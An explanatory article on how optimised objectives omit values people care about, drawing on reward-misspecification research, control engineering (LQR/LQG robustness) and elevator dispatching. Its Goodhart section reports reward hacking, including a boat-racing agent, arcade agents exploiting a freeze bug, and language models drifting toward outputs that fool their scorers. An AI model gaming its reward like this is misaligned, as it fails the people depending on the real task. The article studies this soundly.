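# Unmodelled values in reward functions: what happens when an optimised objective leaves out what people care about

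## What a reward function is and what it can leave out

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. Engineers use it to tell an automated system what to aim for, and the system then searches for the behaviour that gives the highest total. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, but people use the same idea wherever they plan by computer. Control engineers minimise a cost, and operations researchers who schedule trucks and crews call it an objective. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat a cost as a reward with the sign reversed.

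A reward function can reflect only what its designers thought of and found a way to measure. People usually want more than that, so a system can score very well and still leave them worse off.

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions in each situation. R(s, a, s′) is the reward when action a takes the system from state s to state s′. The rewards along one run τ add up to G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and the score of a policy π is its expected total reward, J(π) = E[G(τ)]. Two policies therefore get the same score if they differ only in something that R does not depend on. If including that thing lowers the score even slightly, the best-scoring policy leaves it out.

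A classroom exercise shows how easily this happens. In 2009 Bob Santilli, a senior project manager at the delivery company UPS, visited his daughter's fifth-grade class on Career Day and asked the children for the most efficient route through six stops on a suburban errand run. Six stops allow 720 orders. The children worked out their routes and began to pick them over, and one girl objected that her mother would never buy food that spoils and then leave it in the car all day while she was at work. Santilli told the story in Nautilus' *Unhappy Truckers and Other Algorithmic Problems*. (He supplied the word "perishable"; the melting ice cream is the journalist's addition.)

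Suppose someone turns the exercise into a program, and that shopping before work means 40 minutes of driving while shopping after work means 46. The program's reward function is negative driving time. This is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that the program optimises in place of what the family wants. The true value of a route is how good it is, all things considered, for the people it affects. The condition of the food is an omitted value, because it matters to the family but has no term or constraint in the objective. The program therefore chooses shopping before work, which saves the mother six minutes but leaves the ice cream in a hot car until evening. Santilli distinguishes a feasible plan, which meets all the mathematical constraints, from an implementable one, which a person can carry out. The errand route is both feasible and implementable, but the mother would still be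 annoyed with the result.

### Four faults that look alike

An optimiser can produce a disappointing result because its reward function has no term for a value, gives a value the wrong weight, or measures a value badly, or because its model of the world is wrong. Only the first of these is an omission in the strict sense.

In a simple example from Knox and colleagues, a self-driving car that is rewarded for progress but not for its passengers' experience may learn to accelerate and jerk in ways that passengers dislike. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe a subtler case in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies to set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas. The proxy reward scored public health and the economy, while the true reward also counted political cost. The larger of two trained networks tightened the rules earlier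 than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. It did well on the proxy, but it imposed restrictions while the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues judged likely to cause unrest. The researchers wrote the "true reward" formula too, so the experiment shows what happens when a known value is left out, but not what else the true reward lacked.

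A reward function can include a value but give it the wrong weight. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and used each to score two trips, one that ends in a crash halfway to the destination and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving exactly as good as staying parked, and compared the results with human records. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score at least as well by driving as by staying parked. Road standards do not apply to one of the nine, which came from a racing video game, but they do apply to the rest. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found three years later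 that driving researchers were still giving reward design too little attention.

How much a wrong weight matters depends on how the available options compare. If the errand program adds a penalty of w minutes for spoiled food, it shops first whenever 40 + w is less than 46. Any penalty below six minutes therefore produces the same route as no penalty, and any penalty above six produces the right one, even if the family would have put the loss at an hour. Pan and colleagues found something similar. Of four proxies with misjudged weights, only one lowered the true reward. But small errors can also be ruinous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can reach a valuable goal by way of a stepping stone, but must spend a very long time elsewhere after each visit to the goal. If the proxy gives the stepping stone a twentieth of the goal's reward, the policy with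 the highest average proxy reward stays on the stepping stone.

Omitting a value is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero, but an omission needs a different repair from other wrong weights. A team that has set the penalty for collisions too low already has a collision count in its logs and a coefficient to raise, whereas a team that has never thought about groceries has no data on them and no coefficient to change.

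When a value is measured badly, the reward function has a term for it, but the term tracks the wrong thing. The errand program might penalise minutes of driving with food aboard, in which case leaving the food in a parked car for eight hours would carry no penalty. Pan and colleagues built an example in a traffic simulation where cars from a ramp merge onto a highway. They wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp, so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because some people were stuck on the ramp. Pan and colleagues class both this case and the missing political cost as "ontological" misspecification, meaning that the proxy uses different criteria to capture the same concept.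 For the study of omission, it is better to separate the two cases, since the traffic reward did include a measure related to congestion, though a poor one, while political cost was not measured at all.

For rewards that a machine learns from people's judgements, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes bad measurement as a mixture:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable an answer actually is, s is a feature that people happened to favour in their recorded preferences even though it doesn't make answers acceptable, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reward that tracks q. Training raises the reward r, and it can do so by raising s.

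The line between bad measurement and omission is not always clear. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) observe in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that clicks and watch time are easy to measure but often leave out wellbeing or work against it. Rewarding clicks is bad measurement if the company means them to stand for users' enjoyment, but it omits users' wellbeing if the company only wants clicks.

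A wrong model of the world is a separate problem from an incomplete objective, and it can cause failure even when the objective is right. A program that gives spoiled food the right penalty will still fail if its map puts the supermarket on the wrong side of the river. Ranga Nuggehalli, the principal scientist on UPS's routing project, told Nautilus that when the project gave bad results early on, the team could not tell whether the algorithm or the data was at fault. The problem turned out to be the maps, so adding a term to the objective would not have helped.

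### Goodhart's law and the exploited loophole

In the mid-1970s the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about targets for the money supply, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities.

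A measure is a useful sign of quality as long as the two rise and fall together, which they do only across the cases people have met so far. Among the errand routes that families drive, a shorter one is usually better, because families ruled out the food-spoiling routes long ago. A program that searches all 720 orders puts those routes back among the candidates and favours them whenever they are shorter. A good correlation beforehand is therefore weak protection. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, yet optimising the proxy still did damage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same pattern in language models, where a high score goes with real quality early in training, but later training pushes the model towards kinds of output that the scorer has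 rarely encountered, for which surface features dominate the score.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy objective in a way that lowers the true value. The best-known examples are loopholes, which let a system collect the reward without doing the task. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a program in a boat-racing game that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Pan and colleagues trained agents on an old arcade game, rewarding them for surviving while shooting little, and some of the agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level. An errand program that was rewarded for short routes but not required to visit the stops would get a perfect score by reporting a route of zero minutes.

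The program that ruins the ice cream visits every stop by the shortest route, exactly as its builders asked. Knox and colleagues object that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective, and their objection is especially apt when the flaw is an omission. Their test for a loophole compares a run that contains the bad behaviour with a minimally altered run that does not, and checks whether the worse run scores higher. The test would flag both the spoiled food and the burning boat, so it does not separate the two cases. They differ in how the behaviour looks to the people who built the system. A boat going in circles is obviously wrong, but a short route looks like success until someone opens the car door and checks the food.

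That difference affects which faults remain after development. All eight research teams who described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their driving rewards by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car behaved. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature. Trial and error is much less likely to reveal that a reward omits a value whose absence nobody in the laboratory is in a position to notice, such as passenger comfort when the car has no passengers.

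### What people know and have not listed

Asking people what they want and writing it all down would still leave things out of a reward function, partly because people know things they cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and even while holding a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi argued that we attend to a whole, such as staying upright or recognising a face, by relying on many particulars we are not attending to. Our knowledge is tacit to the extent that we cannot say what those particulars are. A medical student can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook, but the list is useless until she has practised at the bedside. The British police of Polanyi's day had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a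 likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others.

Polanyi thought such knowledge could be made partly explicit. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill. But he held that these studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate acts must still find the knack of combining them.

In the study of reward functions, it helps to use "tacit knowledge" a little more broadly, to mean know-how that people use but have not put into words, whether or not they could. The rule about groceries is easy to put into words. It had gone unlisted because nobody needed to say it, and the girl stated it in a sentence as soon as she saw a bad route. Much working knowledge is harder to extract. Warren Powell, an operations researcher at Princeton, told Nautilus that when he tried to optimise the trucking company Yellow Freight, people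 kept telling him that he could not do that with drivers. He decided he would need a file of 2,000 rules. Then he watched the dispatchers, who dealt every day with a problem his models could not get close to solving, and saw that they worked in pieces and never tried to settle the whole week at once. He said people have ways of solving problems "that no one's been able to articulate".

A hand-tuned system, which people have adjusted from experience without optimising a single stated objective, can contain both sorts of knowledge. Suppose the mother once came home with sour milk and has done the shopping last ever since. She may eventually forget the milk but keep the order of the errands, and anyone who copies her routine will keep the food fresh without knowing why. A program that counts only minutes would rate her routine as six minutes longer than necessary.

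The architect Christopher Alexander built a theory on this mechanism in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964). He argued that traditional buildings fit their inhabitants' needs so well because people altered them slowly, one piece at a time. He thought a full list of requirements would be endless, but anyone can point to a misfit, such as a kitchen that is hard to clean or a front door that visitors cannot find. The builder only has to notice a failure, change something, and leave alone whatever causes no trouble, all without understanding the whole design.

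Alexander illustrated the value of leaving things alone with a hundred lights, each standing for a possible misfit. Each second, a lit light has an even chance of going out, and a dark one may relight if a light connected to it is on. With no connections, all hundred are out within seconds. If every light can relight all the others, they must all happen to go out at the same moment, which takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. With ten separate groups of ten, it takes about 2¹⁰ seconds, or a quarter of an hour. Piecemeal correction works when each repair disturbs only a few neighbours. An optimiser that redraws an entire schedule overnight may disturb every part of it and undo years of small repairs whose reasons nobody recorded.

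The older system isn't necessarily right. Alexander admitted that he had exaggerated the contrast between traditional and modern design, and his mechanism works only if people make corrections faster than circumstances change. When cheap aniline dyes reached the Slovak peasants who wove famously subtle shawls, the shawls turned crude at once. Habit can also preserve waste. Yellow Freight had about 700 local terminals until Powell's model showed that having so many made the trucks travel farther, and the company later ran 400. A system that people correct in response to complaints also reflects the interests of those whose complaints were heard.

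To show that an omitted value is the reason a new optimiser disappoints people, one needs to know what objective its builders wrote down and what that objective left out. It also matters who noticed the omission, because a complaint from a driver or a passenger is often the first evidence that the value existed. One also has to rule out other causes, since bad data, a faulty model or a hasty rollout can produce the same complaints from the same people. In Santilli's classroom, the objective was the efficiency of the route and the missing value was the food. A fifth-grader noticed the omission before anyone had driven the route, so nothing else could have gone wrong.

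## Industrial control: optimal regulators and hand-tuned loops

Control engineers met the problem of incomplete objectives early, in a method for designing regulators, which are devices that hold something steady. The method's whole objective fits on one line, so anyone can check what it leaves out. A regulator on a water tank repeatedly measures the level, compares it with the level the operators want, and moves a valve to reduce the difference as demand and supply pressure change. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop.

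The usual hand-tuned controller sets the valve position u from the error e, the gap between the wanted value and the measured one:

u = K(e + (1/Tᵢ)∫e dt + T_d de/dt)

The proportional, integral and derivative terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. To tune the controller, an engineer disturbs the plant slightly, watches how it recovers, and adjusts K, Tᵢ and T_d until the plant settles quickly without oscillating. She never writes down exactly what a good recovery is. If she has seen valves stick and sensors drift, she also leaves a margin for that, often from experience rather than by calculation.

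### From weights to a control law

The linear-quadratic method starts from a model of the plant. The engineer lists the plant's deviations from its desired condition in a vector x, the state, and the control adjustments in a vector u, and writes

ẋ = Ax + Bu

where A describes how deviations develop if nobody intervenes and B describes the effect of the controls. She then chooses two tables of weights, Q for deviations and R for control effort, and minimises

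J = ∫₀^∞ (x′Qx + u′Ru) dt

In the simplest case, x′Qx is a weighted sum of squared deviations and u′Ru is a weighted sum of squared adjustments. Under mild conditions, exactly one stabilising controller minimises J, the feedback law u = −Kx. The gains are K = R⁻¹B′X, where X solves the Riccati equation A′X + XA + Q − XBR⁻¹B′X = 0. The engineer uses judgement to choose Q and R, and standard software then computes K.

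Mirkin's *Control Theory*, a lecture course at the Technion in Israel, gives an example with two connected tanks. They obey ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂ + u and ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂, where u is the change in inflow to the first tank. If the cost is x₁² + ru² and r is 1, the best law is u = −(0.53x₁ + 0.17x₂). Reducing r to 0.01 lowers the penalty on control effort, and the law becomes u = −(9.13x₁ + 0.77x₂), so the pump reacts about 17 times as hard to the same error in the first tank. Neither cost includes a term for whether the two levels move in step. When Mirkin gives equal weight to errors in the second tank and to the levels falling out of step, the law becomes u = 1.59x₁ − 3.17x₂, which reverses the sign of the response to the first tank. Mirkin warns students that "no performance index can reflect all our requirements" and tells them to treat optimisation as a design tool, since every controller is optimal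 for some cost function and not every optimal controller makes sense.

Choosing the weights can be as hard as the tuning it replaces. Born and Kai (1975), in *Optimal Control Theory (OWEM) Applied to a Helicopter in the Hover*, a Princeton report for NASA, observed that the theory treats Q and R as given, while designers find them by experience and repeated simulation. The numerical values of the weights have no obvious relation to how the finished system moves. A common first guess is to divide each squared quantity by the square of its largest acceptable value, but this usually needs revision.

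Born and Kai computed the weights automatically, leaving the designer one number to set. Their general formula did not account for limits on acceleration. For the hovering helicopter, the acceleration limit required a setting of about 800 and the desired attitude response required about 3,200, so they rescaled some of the errors by a quarter to satisfy both. They also wanted the helicopter's characteristic frequencies to stay about the same when the pilot switched to manual control. J has no term for that requirement, and they used engineering judgement to include it.

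### The objections from industry

By the early 1970s, researchers had proposed linear-quadratic control for holding an industrial plant near a steady operating point. Rosenbrock and McMorran argued in *Good, bad, or optimal?* (1971) that it is usually infeasible for this purpose and can have serious defects where it is feasible. The chemical engineer Foss took up several of their reasons in *Critique of Chemical Process Control Theory* (1973).

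The law u = −Kx needs a value for every entry of x, but a chemical plant measures only a few. An observer can estimate the rest by running a model alongside the plant, but it introduces phase advance, which amplifies measurement noise. The controlled plant may also become unstable if some of the gains drop to zero. This is common in a working plant, because sensors and actuators fail and operators make mistakes. Rosenbrock and McMorran also objected to the word "optimal" because it suggests that a system has good properties in general.

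Foss also thought that control theory was behind practice, although people often complained of a gap between the two and assumed that theory was ahead. In a methanol plant, operators can bleed off more gas to control the build-up of inert gases, but that gas also fuels the furnace. Bleeding off more therefore upsets the furnace temperature, then the steam supply, then the compressors that run on the steam, and the furnace alone takes some 20 minutes to respond. Nobody knows exactly how much coke has built up on the catalyst, and the amount drifts. Scores of papers required perfect measurements of every state, but a designer has only a handful of measurements and valves, and must first decide which measurement should control which valve. Many engineers considered this their most important problem, and optimal control theory assumed that someone had already solved it.

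Foss's criticism of the objective itself is the most relevant to omitted values. He wrote that the weighted sum of squares was "arbitrary and often partly fictitious", which made the resulting controller only arbitrarily optimal. Plants need several measures of performance, some of which conflict, and must above all remain safe when equipment fails. Foss also saw limits in hand-tuned loops. Classical methods worked well for one measurement and one valve, but gave almost no guidance when many variables interacted, and engineers then relied heavily on control arrangements that had worked before. He wanted optimisation to help choose the arrangement.

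### A counterexample in two equations

The linear-quadratic regulator does have a strong property that nobody puts into its objective. Let L(jω) describe what one trip round the loop does to a signal of frequency ω. The loop is on the edge of instability if L equals −1 at some frequency. For a single control, with no terms in J that multiply states by controls, the Riccati equation implies

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

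so L never comes within one unit of −1. The loop gain, the overall strength of the response, can therefore rise without limit or fall by half before the loop fails. The loop also tolerates up to 60 degrees of extra lag in phase. This guarantee assumes that the controller measures every state.

When the regulator cannot measure the full state, engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state and is optimal for an assumed level of random noise. The combination is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. Both halves are robust, and *Control System Design* (Bernhardsson and Åström) recounts that researchers long hoped to prove that the whole was robust too. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose abstract reads "There are none," showed that the combination has no guaranteed robustness margins.

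The counterexample is small enough to work through:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Only y is measurable. The disturbance w has intensity σ, the measurement noise v has intensity 1, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal regulator gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now suppose the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if

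1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

When q and σ are both 1, d and f are about 4.24 and their product is about 17.9. The first condition then fails once m exceeds 1.056, so an actuator 6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. Smaller weights barely help. As q and σ approach zero, d and f approach 4, and the two conditions allow a rise of at most 1/16, or 6.25%, and a fall of at most 1/8, or 12.5%. The full stability test allows even smaller falls, and in this limit the loop fails at a fall of about 7.6%. With q and σ at 10,000, a rise of just 0.01% makes the system unstable. Doyle pointed out that engineers often reduced the penalty on control effort or assumed stronger disturbances, believing this made a design less sensitive, but here it makes the design more sensitive.

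A PID controller can also stabilise this system. The table compares it with the two optimal designs, with q and σ set to 1. The PID settings come from the simple SIMC tuning rule, with a chosen response time of 0.1.

| Controller | Lowest stable gain (normal = 100%) | Highest stable gain | Extra delay tolerated (time units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic, both states measured | 47% | no limit | 0.27 |
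| LQG, one measurement | 92% | 106% | 0.13 |
| PID, one measurement | 33% | no limit | 0.08 |

The PID controller tolerates changes in gain far better than the LQG controller, but it tolerates less added delay. It also amplifies rapid measurement noise by a factor of up to 1,000, compared with less than six for LQG. The LQG calculation accounts for both control effort and sensor noise, so its solution keeps control effort and noise amplification low.

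### Can better tuning rescue the optimal method?

The textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* explains that an LQG loop still has good margins at two points inside the controller, but has no guaranteed margins at the plant's input and output. The valves and sensors there drift, while the controller is usually software and does not.

One remedy is to design the filter for fictitious noise. In the two-equation example, the designer can assume that the disturbance enters only through the second equation, alongside the control, with an intensity of a million. The filter is then no longer optimal for the real disturbance, but the loop tolerates gains from about half to six times the normal value. Doyle and Gunter Stein developed this idea into a general procedure, loop transfer recovery, in papers of 1979 and 1981. According to *Multivariable Feedback Control*, its main limitation is that it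 fails on plants that first respond in the wrong direction. Foss had named such a plant, a synthesis reactor whose temperature can initially move the wrong way. Full recovery also requires very high gains, so designers usually stop short of it and pick an acceptable controller from several candidates. Ursu and Toader (2026) were still studying the problem nearly half a century after the counterexample, in *About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator*.

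Defenders of LQG can fairly reply that a competent engineer checks the margins and changes the weights, and that a good engineer can make almost any method work for a plant with one input and one output. But skilled people can miss poor margins when the score improves. The lecturers Bernhardsson and Åström concluded that "even the masters can make a bad design with LQG" after re-examining a textbook controller for an aircraft in gusty wind. Its designers had added a penalty on two states to suppress a slow oscillation. The oscillation shrank greatly, but the new controller became unstable if the gain changed by 5%.

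Simple tuning rules can fail in the same way. *Multivariable Feedback Control* applies the classic Ziegler–Nichols rule to a process that first responds in the wrong direction, which gives a controller gain of 1.13. The loop is stable on the expected process but unstable on a plausible variant whose steady response is a third stronger and whose timing also differs. Cutting the gain, for instance to 0.31, makes the loop stable on the variant. Hand-tuned loops are robust because engineers leave a margin, which a PID formula does not supply by itself.

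### A missing value or a wrong model?

Robustness can be read as an omitted value here, because the objective J has no term for how much the plant can change before the loop fails. The optimal controller therefore gives up stability margin for any reduction in J, as the errand program gave up the ice cream.

But the people running the plant want robustness mainly because they want small deviations, and J already penalises deviations. If the actuator is 10% stronger than modelled, the fragile LQG controller lets deviations grow without limit, so J is infinite. The designer could have ruled the controller out by evaluating J on that plant too, but considered only one plant and treated its gain as certain. A fault in the model therefore explains Doyle's example better than an omission from the objective does.

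The repair still involves a choice of values, because engineers designing for a range of plants must decide how wide that range should be and whether to protect the average case or the worst one. *Multivariable Feedback Control* reports that George Zames, whose 1981 work helped start the field of robust control, blamed LQG's fragility on its objective, an integral criterion that adds up performance over all frequencies. He also faulted its model, which treats disturbances as random noise, because he thought this was often unrealistic. The H-infinity method that followed minimises the worst peak instead. Its users still have to choose weights, and the textbook notes that engineers sometimes stop its search early because a less extreme solution balances conflicting aims better.

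The frequencies that Born and Kai wanted to preserve for the pilot are a clearer case of omission. Even with a perfect model of the helicopter, a designer would still have to know that pilots take over manually and think to include that handover in the objective.

### What industry uses

Many plants now combine simple loops with optimisation. Model predictive control uses a plant model to calculate the best series of moves over the near future, makes the first move, then measures again and repeats the calculation. Engineers can give it explicit limits on temperatures, flows and valve positions, which a standard linear-quadratic cost lacks. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, many refineries and petrochemical plants worldwide use it, usually to keep a plant at its most profitable operating point. But they have struggled to sustain the benefits,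 and engineers looking for the cause must check the basic control loops and instruments as well as the optimiser.

Simple loops can also perform well on the measure an optimiser uses. Grimholt (2018) compared the SIMC tuning rule with mathematically optimal settings for a standard process model that combines one lag with a delay. For a controller with only proportional and integral terms, the rule came close to the optimum except where delay dominated. Adding a small amount of derivative action brought it close there too, but required more control effort.

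Older arrangements can also be hard to replace because their purpose is unclear. *Optimal operation and control of heat to power cycles* (2020) describes control systems in thermal power plants that have evolved through industrial practice until their objectives and constraints are hard to identify. Operators often keep established practices mainly because the plant has always run that way. An engineer writing an explicit objective for such a plant cannot tell from the settings alone which ones protect something and which are habit.

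## Elevators: minimising waiting time

When someone in a large building presses the elevator button, a program called the dispatcher decides which car to send. People once did this job, and engineers later replaced them with simple rules based on experience. An objective made only of waiting time leaves out the ride, because a wait ends when the passenger steps into the car. Waiting time is still the obvious thing for a dispatcher to minimise, since passengers care about it and a simulator can measure it exactly.

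Most buildings have up and down buttons on each landing and floor buttons inside the cars. A landing call therefore gives the dispatcher a direction, but not the number of people waiting or their destinations. The dispatcher also has many possible plans to choose from, because N calls can be shared among L cars in Lᴺ ways. Siikonen (2024), in *Current and future trends in vertical transportation*, gives the example of eight cars serving 20 floors. Passengers there can register up to 38 landing calls at once, which allows about 2 × 10³⁴ plans, far too many to check before the next call.

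### Three cars and one call

Peters (2014), in *Elevator Dispatching*, explains the common dispatching rules using an example with three cars and a passenger on floor 7 who wants to go down. The simplest rule sends the nearest car that has time to stop. A better one estimates each car's time of arrival, adding 10 seconds for any stop on the way. A further refinement gives a bonus to a car already due to stop at floor 7 to let someone out.

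| Rule | Car A | Car B | Car C | Car sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest car | 15 m | 10 m | 5 m | C |
| Estimated time of arrival | 15 + 10 = 25 s | 10 s | 5 s | C |
| Arrival time with bonus for a shared stop | 25 s | 10 − 10 = 0 s | 5 s | B |

With the bonus, the passenger on floor 7 waits ten seconds instead of five. In return, car C doesn't have to stop, which spares anyone riding in it an interruption. Peters recommends the bonus for busy systems, because fewer stops let the same cars carry more people.

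The ten-second bonus is a hand-tuned stand-in for the interests of people who have not pressed a button yet, which nobody calculates. An engineer who judged the bonus only by how long the present caller waits would remove it. The manufacturer Otis extended this approach with its relative system response rule, which adds up weighted bonuses and penalties for every car. According to *Submodular Function Maximization for Group Elevator Scheduling* (2017), this score has no explicit relation to average waiting time. The nearest-car rule is easier to explain, but it tends to bunch the cars so that several reach the same floor together.

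All these rules work within limits on how a car may behave. Siikonen lists four from a 1970 study by Closs: a car may not stop where nobody gets on or off, pass a floor where a rider wants to get out, take on a passenger who wants to go the other way, or reverse with people inside. Obeying these limits can make people wait longer. If one person on a landing is going up and another is going down, both could board the rising car. The car would not have to come back for the second person, whose waiting time would fall to almost nothing. Minimising waiting time alone would therefore favour letting both board, but the second person would have to travel in the wrong direction first, and Peters reports that people generally consider this unacceptable.

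### A program that learned to dispatch

In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto (1995) trained a dispatcher in a simulated building with ten floors and four cars. They simulated the end of the working day, when nearly everyone is going down to the lobby. Each car held 20 people, took 1.45 seconds to pass a floor at full speed and lost about seven seconds at each stop.

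They considered four objectives: the average wait, the average total time spent waiting and riding, the share of passengers who wait more than a minute, and the sum of squared waits. They chose the last, which tends to keep waits short while encouraging fair service.

Each car had its own learning program, which estimated Q(x, a), the future cost of taking action a in situation x. After each decision, the program adjusted its estimate towards

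∫ e^(−β(τ−tₓ)) r_τ dτ + e^(−β(t_y−tₓ)) min_b Q(y, b)

The integral runs from the time of the decision, tₓ, to the car's next decision at t_y. At each time τ, r_τ is the sum of the squared waiting times so far of everyone still waiting. The second term is the lowest estimated cost from the new situation y onwards, and β makes later costs count for less. A small neural network stored the estimates. Its inputs included which buttons people had pressed, how long ago they had pressed them, and where the cars were. The cars all received the same cost signal but had no direct information about one another's choices, so they had to learn to cooperate through that signal. At first they chose largely at random, and Crites and Barto reduced the randomness over 60,000 hours of simulated operation.

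Each program decided only whether its car should stop at the next floor or continue, because five constraints ruled out its other choices. Two came from passengers' expectations. A car could not pass a floor where a rider wanted to get out, and could not turn round until it had served every rider going its way. Crites and Barto added the other three from their own knowledge of the problem. A car could not stop without a reason, could not pick people up where another car had already stopped, and had to prefer going up when it had a choice.

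The limits based on expectations protect people already in a car. Squared waiting time doesn't include their time, so a system could reduce it by carrying them past their floor to reach somebody on a landing. Crites and Barto ruled this out with a hard constraint, a limit that a system may never break.

They compared the learned dispatcher with several others. The sector rule resembled the dispatchers in many real buildings. Load balancing tried to keep the cars equally full, and another rule gave priority to the highest floor with people waiting. The two strongest rivals searched through possible plans: one, called FIM, minimised a load function, while the other, ESA, looked for the fastest way to empty the building if nobody else arrived. Both needed so much computing that they would have been hard to run in real time, and ESA used queue lengths that a real elevator system would not know.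 The results for traffic going only down were:

| Dispatcher | Average wait | Average squared wait | Average wait plus ride | Waits over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector rule | 21.4 s | 674 | 47.7 s | 1.12% |
| Load balancing | 19.4 s | 658 | 53.2 s | 2.74% |
| Highest floor first | 16.8 s | 396 | 48.6 s | 0.16% |
| FIM | 16.0 s | 359 | 47.9 s | 0.11% |
| ESA | 15.1 s | 338 | 47.1 s | 0.25% |
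| Learned, one network per car | 14.7 s | 313 | 41.7 s | 0.07% |

The learned dispatcher did best on every measure, including total journey time, even though its objective left out the time spent riding. The omission did no visible harm here. Nearly everyone was going to the lobby, and a car that got there sooner could also return sooner for the people still waiting.

### What squaring the wait decides

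The choice of measure can change which dispatcher looks better. Load balancing beat the sector rule on average wait, but more than twice as many of its passengers waited over a minute. When Crites and Barto added some passengers going up, the learned dispatcher still had a shorter average wait than FIM (16.9 seconds against 17.9), but 1.4% of its passengers waited over a minute, compared with 0.5% under FIM.

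Squaring waiting times determines how much one passenger's wait counts relative to another's. Suppose one plan makes two passengers wait 10 and 50 seconds, and another makes each of them wait 32. The first plan has the lower total wait (60 seconds against 64), but the second has the lower sum of squares (2,048 against 2,600). An extra second for someone who has waited 40 seconds adds about four times as much to the sum of squares as it does for someone who has waited 10.

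The penalty used in training rose even more steeply with waiting time. It added up each person's squared wait at every moment, so a wait of W seconds contributed ∫₀ᵂ w² dw = W³/3, before later penalties were discounted. The penalty for someone who has waited 40 seconds therefore grows 16 times as fast as for someone who has waited 10.

Peters (2023), in *The Global Dispatcher*, also describes giving each additional second more weight than the last, but his reason is the disproportionate "pain" of long waits. Researchers can try to measure that pain by studying passengers, but if the weights represent fairness, as Crites and Barto suggested, someone has to decide how much time the majority should give up to spare one person a long wait. Appleby, in *Artificial Intelligence in Lift Systems*, argues that people should agree on such priorities and have the AI obey them. It also matters who those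 people are, since some building providers already sell faster service to clients who pay more, which lengthens everyone else's journeys.

### What simulated passengers don't do

Peters warned in 2014 that researchers who apply AI to elevator dispatching study call allocation in detail but sometimes forget other things that affect the service. His examples include faulty measurements and models as well as omitted values.

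During the morning rush, a dispatcher that measures only the time to answer calls can score well while a crowd waits. The crowd at the ground floor registers only one call, and once a car answers it, nobody can register another while that car is loading with its doors open. Several carloads of people may be queuing while empty cars sit upstairs. The usual remedy is to send idle cars to the ground floor in advance, which engineers call parking. *Elevator Group Control with Artificial Intelligence* (Siikonen, 1997) describes another remedy, a control system that estimates how many people arrive at each floor and minimises their waiting and riding times instead of the time to answer calls.

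An elevator car with no room should skip landing calls, and dispatchers often use weight to detect when a car is full. In a hospital, a bed can fill the car long before the load reaches the weight limit. Peters suggests measuring the occupied space instead.

Door times are closer to a true omission, because an objective that counts only seconds leaves out accessibility. Peters notes that better door control sometimes saves more time than clever dispatching. But Appleby points out that closing the doors sooner makes an elevator harder to use for people with impaired mobility, who need longer to reach it. The objective would still reward a dispatcher for shortening the door time, even if that shut those people out. They could appear in the statistics only as passengers with longer waits, or not at all if they gave up.

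Real passengers also behave differently from simulated ones. They press both the up and down buttons, hold the doors, and sometimes give up waiting for a car going down and get into one going up. Passengers who board a car going the wrong way accept a detour that dispatchers try to prevent, perhaps because they chose it themselves. A dispatcher that assumes every button press shows where a passenger wants to go has a faulty model of its passengers, even if its objective is right.

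Peters reports that clients quite often complain that "the statistics are good but the reality is different". He mentions this while advising consultants on how to judge suppliers' claims, but he doesn't name a building or give figures. An omitted value could explain the complaint, but an optimistic simulation or a badly calibrated load sensor could explain it equally well.

There is better evidence that passengers care about the ride as well as the wait. For *Your Lift Journey*, Bird, Peters and colleagues (2016) showed animations of elevator trips to 278 people online. Respondents were happiest while travelling and least happy at a second stop for other passengers. In another question, every trip took 60 seconds, but longer waits came with fewer stops. People who had earlier preferred a 15-second wait typically switched to a 30-second wait to have one stop instead of two. The participants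 were volunteers imagining a journey, and they could see all the options in advance, which people on a landing cannot. Even so, the results support the paper's conclusion that waiting time alone should not be used to measure quality of service.

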